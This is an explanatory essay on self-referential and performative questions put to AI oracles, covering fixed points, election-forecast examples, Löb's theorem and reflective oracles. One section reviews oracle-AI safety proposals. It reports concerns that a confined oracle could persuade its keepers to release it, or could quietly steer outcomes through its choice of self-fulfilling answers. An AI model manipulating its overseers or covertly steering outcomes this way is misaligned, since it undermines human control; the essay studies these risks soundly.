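# Asking AI systems questions about their own answers: self-undermining and self-affirming questions

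## Questions whose correct answer depends on the answer given

Some questions have a correct answer that depends on what the AI system answers. For example, a system that can reply only yes or no cannot correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it replies yes, the correct answer is no, because it did not answer no. If it replies no, the correct answer is yes, because it did answer no.

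Yes and no are both correct answers to "Will your answer to this question be yes?", whereas neither is correct if the last word is changed to "no". Yes is correct because the system has then answered yes, and no is correct because it then hasn't. Since either reply is correct, the person asking learns only which one the system gave.

An earlier version of the puzzle, not about AI, appears near the start of the logician Raymond Smullyan's book *To Mock a Mockingbird*: "Is no your answer to this question?" Bogomolny's *An Impossible Machine* quotes Smullyan's comment that the question has a definite correct answer, which the person asked may know but cannot give, although somebody else might. Daryl McCullough's 2004 Usenet version, reproduced in the forum thread *Self Referential Undecidability Construed as Incorrect Questions*, makes this easier to see by naming the person asked: "Will Jack's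 answer to this question be no?" Jack cannot answer correctly, but a bystander who has just heard him say yes can correctly answer no.

The trap also depends on allowing only "yes" and "no" as answers. One of Bogomolny's correspondents, Terry Wight, argues that "My answer is 'no'" is a good reply, and that only someone who has agreed to say nothing but yes or no gets stuck. Designers can impose the same limit on an AI system. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a system with a short list of permitted answers, in the extreme case just yes and no, because such a small output is unlikely to contain anything dangerous.

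A similar question, "Is the answer to this question 'no'?", from Oxford University Press's *Paradox and flowcharts* (2015), is the liar paradox in the form of a question. It differs in being about the correct answer, whoever gives it, so a bystander has no advantage over Jack in answering it.

### Four patterns for a yes-or-no question

An **oracle** is an AI system whose only permitted output is answers to questions. Its **displayed answer** is the one that someone reads and can act on, rather than one that the system computes and keeps hidden. The **reaction function**, f, maps each answer the system could display to what would be true if it were displayed. A **self-consistent answer** remains correct once displayed, so f(answer) = answer. Mathematicians call such an answer a fixed point of f.

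For a yes-or-no question, f gives the correct answer if the system displays yes and the correct answer if it displays no. Each of these can be yes or no, so there are four possible reaction functions.

| Reaction pattern | Truth if "yes" is displayed | Truth if "no" is displayed | Self-consistent answers | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | yes | yes | yes | ordinary |
| Always no | no | no | no | ordinary |
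| Same as the answer | yes | no | yes and no | self-affirming |
| Opposite of the answer | no | yes | none | self-undermining |

"Is 91 a prime number?" has the always-no pattern, because 91 is 7 times 13 and the correct answer is no whichever answer is given. Nearly every question people ask has one of the two constant patterns, always-yes or always-no, and for those questions "the correct answer" has its usual meaning. The correct answer to "Will your answer be yes?" follows the answer given, and the correct answer to "Will your answer be no?" is the reverse of it.

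A question about the system's own answer is troublesome when a different answer would change the truth. Mentioning the answer is not enough. For example, "Will you reply to this question with a single word?" mentions the answer, but if the system can only choose yes or no, it will reply with a single word either way. The pattern is therefore always yes, and the system should reply yes.

That test is harder to apply than the table suggests, because each use of the system reveals only one of the two entries. If an oracle predicts that a share price will rise and it does, the prediction may have caused the rise, or the price may have been going to rise anyway. Similarly, if the oracle wrongly answers "yes", the correct answer may have been "no" whatever it said, or its "yes" may have made the answer "no". *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026), which works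 with reaction functions for probabilities, leaves this as an open problem. We can observe an outcome only for the report the oracle actually made, so the rest of the reaction function f has to come from a model of how people would have reacted to other reports.

Real cases also tend to be less clear-cut than the table, since displaying "yes" may only make "yes" more likely to be correct. More loosely, then, a question is self-affirming if displaying an answer tends to make that answer right, and self-undermining if displaying an answer tends to make it wrong. Probability forecasts make cases less clear-cut still, because an intermediate probability can sometimes remain accurate after it is read when neither a flat yes nor a flat no would.

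Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend that, when people will read an oracle's answers, it be asked questions whose answers do not depend on anyone knowing them. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer on the list when the oracle displays nothing is still the best when it displays something. For example, suppose an oracle is asked which company's shares will do best next week. If it names the company that was going to win anyway, and investors then buy that company's shares, the company's lead grows and it is still the correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke most want to avoid questions where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

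### Logic, cause and self-knowledge

A question can relate to a system's own answer through logic, causation or self-knowledge. Writers on self-reference often conflate these three relations, but they need different remedies.

The dependence is logical when the question refers to its own answer and the meanings of the words are enough to determine whether that answer is correct. An everyday example is the playground trick "Is the next word you say going to be 'no'?" Nobody has to hear the reply or care about it, and no fact outside the exchange matters, so more data and better forecasting would not help the system.

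The dependence is causal when people act on the answer. Suppose a local radio station has to say at four o'clock whether the ring road will be jammed at five. If it predicts a jam, enough drivers may take other routes to keep the road clear, but if it predicts a clear road, they may all use it and cause a jam. The station is in the same position as Smullyan's reader, even though the question doesn't refer to the station's announcement. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a **performative prediction**.

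The wording of a causal question does not show whether giving an answer will make that answer more or less likely to be correct. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a question-answering system that forecasts a share price a week ahead. Traders who know the forecast use it in their decisions, which may make the forecast come true or may spoil one that would have been right had nobody heard it. The effect depends on what the traders do, so the same question could be self-undermining one week and self-affirming the next.

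A self-undermining answer can be desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. For example, if an oracle predicts that a dam will fail, someone may fix the dam because of the warning, and the dam then holds. The prediction was wrong, read literally, but it was useful because it led to the repair. A scoring scheme that considers only whether predictions came true will penalize the oracle for it.

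Questions of self-knowledge, by contrast, ask about an answer other than the reply itself. They ask what the system will say on another occasion, or whether something it has already said is right. For example, one friend asks another, "If I ring you on Saturday and ask for help with the move, will you say yes?" Or a colleague gives the time of a train and someone asks, "Are you sure?" In the simplest case, the reply does not change the answer it is about. The reaction function is then constant and there is exactly one correct reply, as with the question about 91, though the system may have no way of knowing it. When a model is asked what it will answer or do in another run, its forecast is a **self-prediction**.

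A prediction about one's own answer can help cause that answer. A friend who promises on Tuesday to help may feel bound by the promise to say yes on Saturday. Something similar can happen with a language model if its first reply is still in its context when it is asked the second question. A test of self-prediction therefore has to ask the two questions in separate contexts.

The remedies therefore differ. Hiding the answer from every reader stops it from affecting the outcome through people's reactions, since drivers cannot react to a bulletin they never hear. It does not help with the playground trick if the question is about the word the system produces, because the system still produces that word. Nor does it help a system that does not know how it will behave in the future.

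### Why answering only looked safer than acting

The idea of restricting a powerful AI to answering questions came out of worries about systems more capable than people. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the proposal in detail, including ways to control an oracle, such as physical confinement, and human weaknesses, such as the risk that it persuades its keepers to do what it wants. By the wiki's account, the paper cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than AI systems free to act. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with two other designs, the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives by itself. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a reading-group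 summary of the chapter, gives the main reason for preferring oracles to genies. Builders who plan to isolate the system anyway may as well ask it for blueprints and do the building themselves, so that no output takes effect unless a person acts on it. The summary adds Bostrom's warning that the ranking of these designs by safety is less obvious than it looks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different objection in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He argued that answering hard questions already requires a goal and a lot of optimisation, because the system must find good problem-solving strategies, acquire information and pick the few right answers from an enormous number of wrong ones. The wiki entry extends this argument to an oracle that takes more computing power to make its beliefs more accurate. The argument is a good reason to think that an oracle needs some optimisation, but a weaker reason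 to think that the optimisation must reach outside the oracle's box. Whether searching for true answers leads the system to try to change the world presumably depends on how people train and reward it.

Self-reference is a problem for the hope even if Yudkowsky is wrong on that point. An oracle might have no wish to escape, no interest in computing power and a perfect record of honesty. As long as each question has one correct answer, honesty determines what the oracle displays, and its makers can fairly say it reports facts. But "Will this share rise over the next week?" may be a self-affirming question if investors follow the oracle, since whichever answer it gives would turn out to be true. Honesty then cannot determine which answer the oracle gives, even though that answer affects whether the share rises. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the oracle in such a case as "not so much describing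 the outcome, but determining it".

Restricting an oracle to yes-or-no answers helps little here. The restriction is a sensible precaution against an oracle that might persuade people to release it, but it only limits what a message can contain, not what the message causes. With a self-affirming question, a one-word answer is enough to determine which answer turns out to be correct.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the company raises. In the story, an announced probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make itself true, though 0.8 only precariously. The founder's question doesn't settle which number the oracle should give, so the oracle makes a decision about her company on other grounds. Heitzig calls this discretion, and he is concerned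 that a capable system could learn to use it, for instance by favouring answers that lead to more predictable worlds. This is an argument about what could happen in principle, illustrated with a fictional case. The choice could also be made without any purpose, for instance if the system gave whichever answer its training data happened to make more familiar, but the company's prospects would still depend on something nobody had examined.

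People who design oracles today try to work around this problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training never rewards it for the effects of its own published predictions. The predictor can estimate the reaction function, meaning what would follow from publishing a given prediction, but separate code chooses what to publish. That code uses explicit criteria that people can audit to pick among several self-consistent predictions, and it can choose the one that comes closest if none is self-consistent. Heitzig prefers to remove this choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities, using a rule its designers set in advance.

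## Working out which answers would survive being displayed

Anyone with an estimate of the reaction function can work out which answers to a question are self-consistent before displaying any of them:

1. List the answers the system could display.
2. Estimate what would be true after people had read each one.
3. Mark every answer that matches its own estimate.
4. Count the marks.
5. Check whether each marked answer is stable. It is stable if someone who starts from a slightly different answer, and keeps replacing it with what would then be true, ends up back at the marked one.

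A yes-or-no question has only two answers to check, which gives the four patterns in the earlier table. A percentage can take too many values to check one at a time, so finding the ones that survive takes a little algebra.

### A forecast that moves the vote

Suppose candidate A will get 60% of the vote if no newspaper prints a forecast. Some voters drift towards whoever seems to be losing, so each percentage point by which a printed forecast exceeds 50% costs A 0.4 of a point. A forecast below 50% helps A at the same rate. If p is the printed forecast, A's share is

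f(p) = 0.60 − 0.4(p − 0.5).

A forecast of 60% was correct as long as nobody read it. Once the newspaper prints it, A gets 56%.

| Printed forecast | A's share of the vote | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points too low |
| 55% | 58% | 3 points too low |
| 57.1% | 57.2% | under 0.1 of a point |
| 60% | 56% | 4 points too high |
| 65% | 54% | 11 points too high |

Setting f(p) equal to p gives 1.4p = 0.80, so the self-consistent forecast is about 57.1%. A's share falls as the forecast rises, so the two can be equal only once.

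The newspaper could also find the self-consistent forecast, 57.1%, by repeated correction. It starts with 60% and calculates that A would then get 56%. It tries 56%, which would give 57.6%, and then 57.6%, which would give just under 57%. These three forecasts miss 57.1% by about 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5 points, alternately above and below. Each miss is 0.4 times the size of the one before because the slope of f is −0.4. Corrections that start close enough to a self-consistent answer converge on it if the slope there is between −1 and 1. Nobody can rerun an election, so the newspaper has to calculate these results from an estimate of f.

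If the voters react three times as strongly, each point forecast above 50% lowers A's result by 1.2 points. A self-consistent forecast still exists, at about 54.5%, but repeatedly correcting the forecast no longer leads to it. Starting from 60%, the forecasts go to 48%, 62.4%, 45.1% and 65.9%, swinging wider each time. A newspaper that solved the equation directly could still print 54.5% and be right. An unstable answer is as correct as a stable one, but it is harder to find by trial and error and easier to lose if the forecaster keeps issuing updates.

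Stability matters more when there are several self-consistent answers. In the example of the founder and her startup, Heitzig gives a formula for the reaction whose slope is about 0.49 at a forecast of 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. Corrections that start just below 0.8 therefore slide down towards 0.1, and those that start just above it climb to 0.9. Heitzig assumes that the startup's chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer. Starting from there, the corrections go to about 0.31, then 0.23, and on down towards 0.1, so a forecaster who relied on them would never find out that 0.9 was also available. That is a good reason to check the whole range of answers, even if correction settles down quickly. (Which of the surviving answers a system scored for accuracy would report is another matter.)

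The same condition on the slope applies in machine learning, where companies retrain models on data that earlier versions of those models have influenced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review a theorem about when this retraining settles on a stable model. In the theorem, ε is how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error), and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which corresponds to the 0.4 in the poll. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges on a model that is the best available for the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber, since nothing in the data it produces counts against it, though a different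 model might have done better on the data *it* would have produced.

### A jump that leaves no match

Voters may care only about who is ahead. Suppose that any forecast of 50% or more for A makes her supporters complacent and she gets 45%, while any lower forecast alarms them and she gets 55%. Then no forecast is self-consistent. If the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the vote share that forecast would produce, it will alternate between 45% and 55% forever. Its smallest possible error is five points, which it gets by printing exactly 50%.

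A forecaster who faces the same situation many times can also randomise. If the newspaper covers hundreds of districts like this one and tosses a coin in each to decide whether to print 49.9% or 50%, the candidates get 55% about half the time and 45% otherwise. The average result is then 50%, almost exactly the average forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can achieve this sort of accuracy efficiently however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within a bounded range. The method runs a forecasting algorithm for n rounds against the real reactions, keeps the rule from each round, and picks one of those rules at random for every new case. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

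This result is less impressive if someone checks the forecasts closely. A reader who looks only at the districts where the newspaper printed exactly 50% will find that the candidate got 45% in every one. The algorithm that Perdomo works through guarantees accuracy only on tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and those tests cannot sharply separate 49.9% from 50%.

### The dispute over public prediction

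The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. A forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so change the economy it described. Morgenstern thought this set social events apart from natural ones. He thought allowing for the reaction would not help, because people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. In the poll, that regress is the sequence 60%, 56%, 57.6% and so on.

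Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains why the two cases together worried social scientists. Social scientists test a theory by checking its predictions, but a false theory can pass if people's expectations bring about what it predicts, and a true one can fail if people react against the prediction. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that helped bring about Oedipus's crimes.

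Two papers replied to Morgenstern in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can change the outcome. In their model of a market, suppliers set their expectations partly by the published price forecast, so the resulting price depends on the forecast. Herbert Simon made the same kind of argument about elections, where a published forecast may shift voters toward the leader or the underdog. Both papers concluded that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed bounds, at least one public forecast will come true.

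For a forecast of a single number, a drawing can prove this. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100%, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve for f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal somewhere. In the poll, the curve starts at 80%, ends at 40%, and crosses the diagonal at 57.1%.

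Forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the shares of four parties, call for Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It states that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region to itself has a fixed point. (A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) Each condition does some work:

- **Continuity** rules out the jump at 50%, where the pencil has to leave the paper.
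- **A closed range** includes its own endpoints. Suppose that announcing any chance of a fire makes a caretaker careful enough to halve it. Zero is then the only self-consistent forecast, and software that can display any probability above zero, but not zero itself, has no correct forecast to give.
- **Convexity** rules out gaps between the possible answers. Yes and no have nothing between them, so a reaction can go from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. This is how "Will your answer to this question be no?" comes to have no self-consistent answer.

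Letting a system display probabilities fills the gap between yes and no, but it only helps if people's reactions are continuous too.

The theorem doesn't depend on repeated correction, although readers of the 1954 papers have thought it did. The philosopher Roger Buck wrote in 1963 that correct public prediction is possible provided that the sequence of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was a tempting mistake. The strong-reaction version of the poll is a counterexample, because its corrections swing further and further apart and yet 54.5% is still a correct forecast.

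Other critics objected to the mathematics. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right about a single choice between two options. But if a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different forecast, A's share moves one vote at a time, and some forecast will be right to within about a vote. Barrow's objection also holds when thousands of people switch at the same round number.

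*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's proof depends more on sociology than on mathematics. This objection has some merit, because the proof assumes that a fixed rule connects forecasts to votes, and people who know about the forecaster's calculation may not keep following that rule. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, raised a difficulty from within economics. In a model of trading under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

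The 1954 result shows that the regress alone doesn't make public prediction impossible, which I think is a more modest claim than a refutation of Morgenstern. It doesn't give a method for finding a self-consistent forecast, which Perdomo's algorithm provides. Such a forecast also isn't always useful. Suppose a school predicts that every pupil has a 50% chance of passing, the teachers therefore treat them all alike, and half of them pass. The forecasts match the results but don't help anyone decide which pupils need attention. Perdomo proves that, in general, forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

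### A machine that does the opposite

The jump in the poll depended on an odd set of voters, but an engineer can build the same behavior deliberately. A **counterpredictive device** takes in a prediction of what it will do and does the opposite. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes a red light when given the prediction "green" and a green light when given "red". Nothing in the box is random, and any programmer could write the equivalent in a few lines.

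The box is a puzzle for anyone who believes the laws of physics are deterministic. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew these laws and the position and momentum of every particle, and could calculate the whole future from them. Such an intelligence should be able to predict which light will flash, but any prediction it shows to the box will be wrong.

Philosophers argued about a slightly different version in the 1960s and 1970s. In a 1965 paper, Michael Scriven argued that counterpredictive behaviour limits prediction even in a deterministic world. In one of his cases, the predictor keeps its prediction to itself, but the person has the same information, does the same calculation, and then does the opposite of the result. The outcome depends on who calculates faster, since a predictor that finishes early enough may get ahead of the person copying it. David Lewis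 and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966, Alvin Goldman wrote about predictions of action in 1968, and I. J. Good published "Free Will and Speed of Computation" in 1971.

The people in this debate had different aims. Popper had made a similar point about classical physics in 1950, to play down the novelty of unpredictability in quantum mechanics. Donald MacKay, who wrote about it from 1960 on, was interested in the logic of predicting one's own choices.

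Ismael requires the predictor to show its prediction to the box. The predictor can have any amount of time and computing power, because the box doesn't act until it has read the prediction. Ismael then argues that determinism doesn't imply that a predictor of the kind Laplace imagined could exist *inside* the world, as a person or a computer does.

Determinism means that the state of the whole world fixes what happens next, but a predictor inside the world can only collect facts about parts of it. In Newton's physics, any list of past events, however long, is compatible with the existence of another body whose pull would change the outcome. The predictor would need to know that its list was complete, and collecting more facts can't establish that. In special relativity, what happens here tomorrow depends partly on events whose light has not reached us today. The facts that fix what the box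 will do are therefore never all available in one place early enough for a predictor to show the box the result. Such a world can be deterministic and contain a working box without contradiction.

This seems right as a defence of determinism, but distant bodies make no practical difference to a box on the next desk. An oracle asked about that box would have a different problem. Its own prediction is one of the causes of the flash, so it has to predict what it will predict, revise its prediction accordingly, and then revise it again. It would have this problem even if it knew every relevant fact about the box. A technician who knows the wiring and sees the oracle display "green", though, can say with confidence that the red light will flash. Ismael agrees that the device is easy to predict when the prediction fed into it is someone else's. The technician has the same advantage as the bystander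 who hears Jack say yes.

If the technician swaps the wires so that the box flashes whichever colour the oracle displays, both answers become self-consistent. Ismael thinks decisions work in much the same way. If someone wonders whether she will decide to go for a walk and answers by deciding, her decision makes the answer true.

### Estimating reactions to answers nobody will see

The technician can read the box's whole reaction function, f, from its wiring diagram. Voters have no such diagram, and each election reveals only one value of f. Suppose a newspaper prints 60% and A gets 56%. Voters may have reacted as described above, or A may have been going to get 56% whatever the newspaper printed, and the single result fits both explanations. In an identical election, the newspaper should print 57.1% if the first is true and 56% if the second is.

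Even the direction of the reaction may be unclear. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, note that polls may move voters towards the leading party or towards a trailing one, and that published findings differ on how strong the two effects are. If the voters in the example moved towards the leading party at the same rate of 0.4, the self-consistent forecast would be 66.7% instead of 57.1%. A newspaper that knew the exact size of the effect but got its direction wrong would choose a forecast nearly ten points from the right one.

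The self-consistent forecast also depends on how many people believe it. If only half as many voters react, the forecast in the original example rises to 58.3%. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how many people will believe the forecast, as well as everything else about the market, so a correct public forecast may exist without anyone finding it.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging about some cases. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding traffic, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after being wrong. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how widely people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people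 fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. These two types are simplifications, and real crowds presumably contain both, in proportions the forecaster would have to estimate.

Repeated forecasting can replace some of this estimation. Perdomo's algorithm doesn't need f, because it learns from the outcomes that follow its own forecasts. That could suit a hospital that forecasts heart disease for thousands of patients and sees what happens to them. It is little use to the founder, whose one startup will give only one result to learn from.

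## Yes-or-no questions that no fixed answer can satisfy

The founder can only guess how her investors will react to a forecast, but a programmer can read a program's reaction function straight from its code. Even exact knowledge of the reaction doesn't always yield a correct answer. Suppose a company sells an oracle that predicts the output of any program that outputs either 0 or 1. A customer then writes a program called Contrary, which has three instructions:

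1. Ask the oracle what Contrary will output.
2. If the oracle returns 1, output 0.
3. If the oracle returns 0, output 1.

Any prediction the oracle gives about Contrary is wrong. Ismael's box of lights behaves the same way, except that someone has to enter the prediction, whereas Contrary gets it directly from the oracle. Contrary's first instruction has to refer to Contrary's own code, and Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such programs exist.

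If the oracle is an ordinary program, the company's claim must be false. If the oracle worked by running each program and recording the output, it would run Contrary, which would call the oracle, which would run Contrary again, and the oracle would never return an answer. A better oracle might detect the loop and stop, but it would still have to return 0 or 1, and Contrary would output the other.

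### The liar sentence, Tarski's theorem and the halting problem

The liar sentence is "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Contrary has the same structure, with "outputs 1" in place of "is true".

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski used this puzzle to prove a theorem. Suppose a formal language has a predicate, True, that applies to exactly its true sentences. If the language can express basic arithmetic, we can number its sentences and use the numbers to refer to them within the language. A standard construction then produces a sentence G that is equivalent to "True('not G')". By the definition of True, "True('not G')" is equivalent to "not G". So G holds exactly when it doesn't hold, which is impossible, and therefore the language can't contain the predicate.

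The halting problem is to write a program that determines, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose somebody had written one. A programmer could then build a second program that uses the first to check its own code, runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The answer is wrong either way, so nobody can write a program that solves the halting problem.

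Logicians can translate "this program eventually stops" into a sentence of arithmetic, so a program that recognised every true sentence of arithmetic would also solve the halting problem. Tarski's theorem goes further and rules out any definition of arithmetical truth within the language of arithmetic, even one that no program could apply.

Extra computing power doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a device could solve the halting problem for all ordinary programs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that a machine with access to the device could predict ordinary programs, but couldn't in general predict another machine that also had access to it. The paper quotes the economist Ken Binmore, who observed in 1987 that a machine can't predict its opponents perfectly while taking part in the game itself. The bystander who hears Jack say yes is in a better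 position because he isn't part of the game.

### A sentence that asserts its own provability

The liar sentence has a self-affirming counterpart, "This sentence is true", which logicians call the truth-teller. We can consistently call it either true or false, just as we can correctly answer either yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be yes?"

Replacing truth with proof removes that freedom. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to "This sentence is provable" is itself provable, where "provable" means provable in a particular formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. The sentence is true if it is provable and false if it isn't, so at first sight either could be the case. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it is provable.

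He did so by way of a more general result, now called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "If S is provable, then S", it can prove S itself. The proof uses a sentence, L, that is equivalent to "If L is provable, then S":

1. Assume that the system proves "If S is provable, then S."
2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that L is provable. Since proofs can be checked mechanically, it is also provable that L is provable. L and "L is provable" together give S, so S is provable.
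3. By the assumption in step 1, S then follows. So the system has now proved "If L is provable, then S."
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can check this proof, and so prove "L is provable".
5. L and "L is provable" together give S.

Henkin's sentence meets the assumption in step 1 automatically, because it is equivalent to its own provability. It is therefore provable, and also true.

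This affects systems that answer only when they have a proof. Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs and prints "yes" if it finds a proof that it will print "yes". By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the program eventually prints "yes". A second program searches for a proof that it will never print "yes", and prints "yes" if it finds one. Finding the proof would make the proved statement false. If the axioms are consistent, the second program therefore searches forever, and it never prints "yes" but can't prove that it won't. Kurt Gödel used a sentence of this kind, "This sentence is not provable", in his incompleteness theorem of 1931.

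Löb's theorem also limits what a system can prove about its own reliability. Suppose a system could prove that everything it proves is true. Then it could prove "If '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem, it could also prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove "If S is provable, then S" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. A system with stronger axioms can prove that everything the weaker one proves is true, but the same limit applies to the stronger system.

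### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Contrary defeats the company's oracle because the oracle has to commit itself to one output. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define an oracle that deals in probabilities instead. It takes two inputs, a program M and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. M can toss coins, and it can call the same oracle. The oracle returns 1 or 0 according to three rules:

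- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may return either, and may choose at random.

A **reflective oracle** is one that satisfies these rules for every threshold and every program that is certain to finish with a 0 or a 1. Each call uses fresh randomness.

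Contrary can now ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and output the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that Contrary outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always return 1 and Contrary would never output 1, a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always return 0 and Contrary would always output 1, also a contradiction. Therefore 1 − q must equal 1/2, and the oracle returns 1 half the time, which the rule for exact equality allows.

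The same steps work for other thresholds. If Contrary asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is above 0.8, the oracle has to return 1 on 20% of calls, so that Contrary outputs 1 on the other 80%.

Randomising does not make the oracle's reply a correct prediction of Contrary's next output. Contrary always outputs the opposite of what the oracle has just returned, so anybody who treated each 1 as a prediction that Contrary was about to output 1 would be wrong every time. The oracle still obeys its rules because they concern the probability that Contrary outputs 1, and either reply is acceptable when that probability equals the threshold. A bystander can estimate the probability by asking about other thresholds. The oracle reliably returns 1 for a threshold of 0.49 and 0 for a threshold of 0.51, so the probability lies between the two.

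If a program copies the oracle's reply instead of reversing it, the oracle has three self-consistent options: it can return 1 always, never, or exactly half the time. Different reflective oracles therefore treat the copying program differently, and the definition doesn't favour any of them. Randomising solves the self-undermining case but doesn't determine the answer in the self-affirming one.

The proof that reflective oracles exist resembles the proof about election forecasts. The rules make the oracle's reply jump from 0 to 1 as M's probability passes p, and a jump like this left the newspaper with no correct forecast. If the oracle can give any mixture of 0 and 1 at the jump, a vertical line joins the two halves of the curve, so the curve must cross the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem, an extension of Brouwer's, covers curves with such vertical stretches. Fallenstein and colleagues use an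 infinite-dimensional version because one oracle has to satisfy the rules for infinitely many programs at once.

Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the oracle for game theory. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty, no pair of choices would be consistent, since one of the players would always switch. Players who consult a reflective oracle about each other choose heads half the time, with the randomness coming from the oracle. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing theirs alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always reach a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

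No reflective oracle is computable, so nobody can run one. If an ordinary program could estimate, even roughly, the probability that the oracle returns 1 for a given query, Contrary could use that estimate instead of calling the oracle. It would output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Contrary would then have no randomness, so the oracle would have to give one fixed reply about it. But Contrary could use the estimate to determine that reply and output the opposite, which is a contradiction. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the oracle's true probabilities. However, a user can't tell how close the latest guess is, and so never knows when to stop.

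Reflective oracles have nevertheless become a standard tool in the theory of ideal prediction. A learner can make sense of another player's behaviour only if its initial beliefs give some probability to that player's strategy. This is hard to arrange when both players are learners, because each one's beliefs have to cover the other's, which cover its own. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reflective oracle to build a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players who hold beliefs about that set. The paper uses the same method to construct a single agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

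*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they observe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

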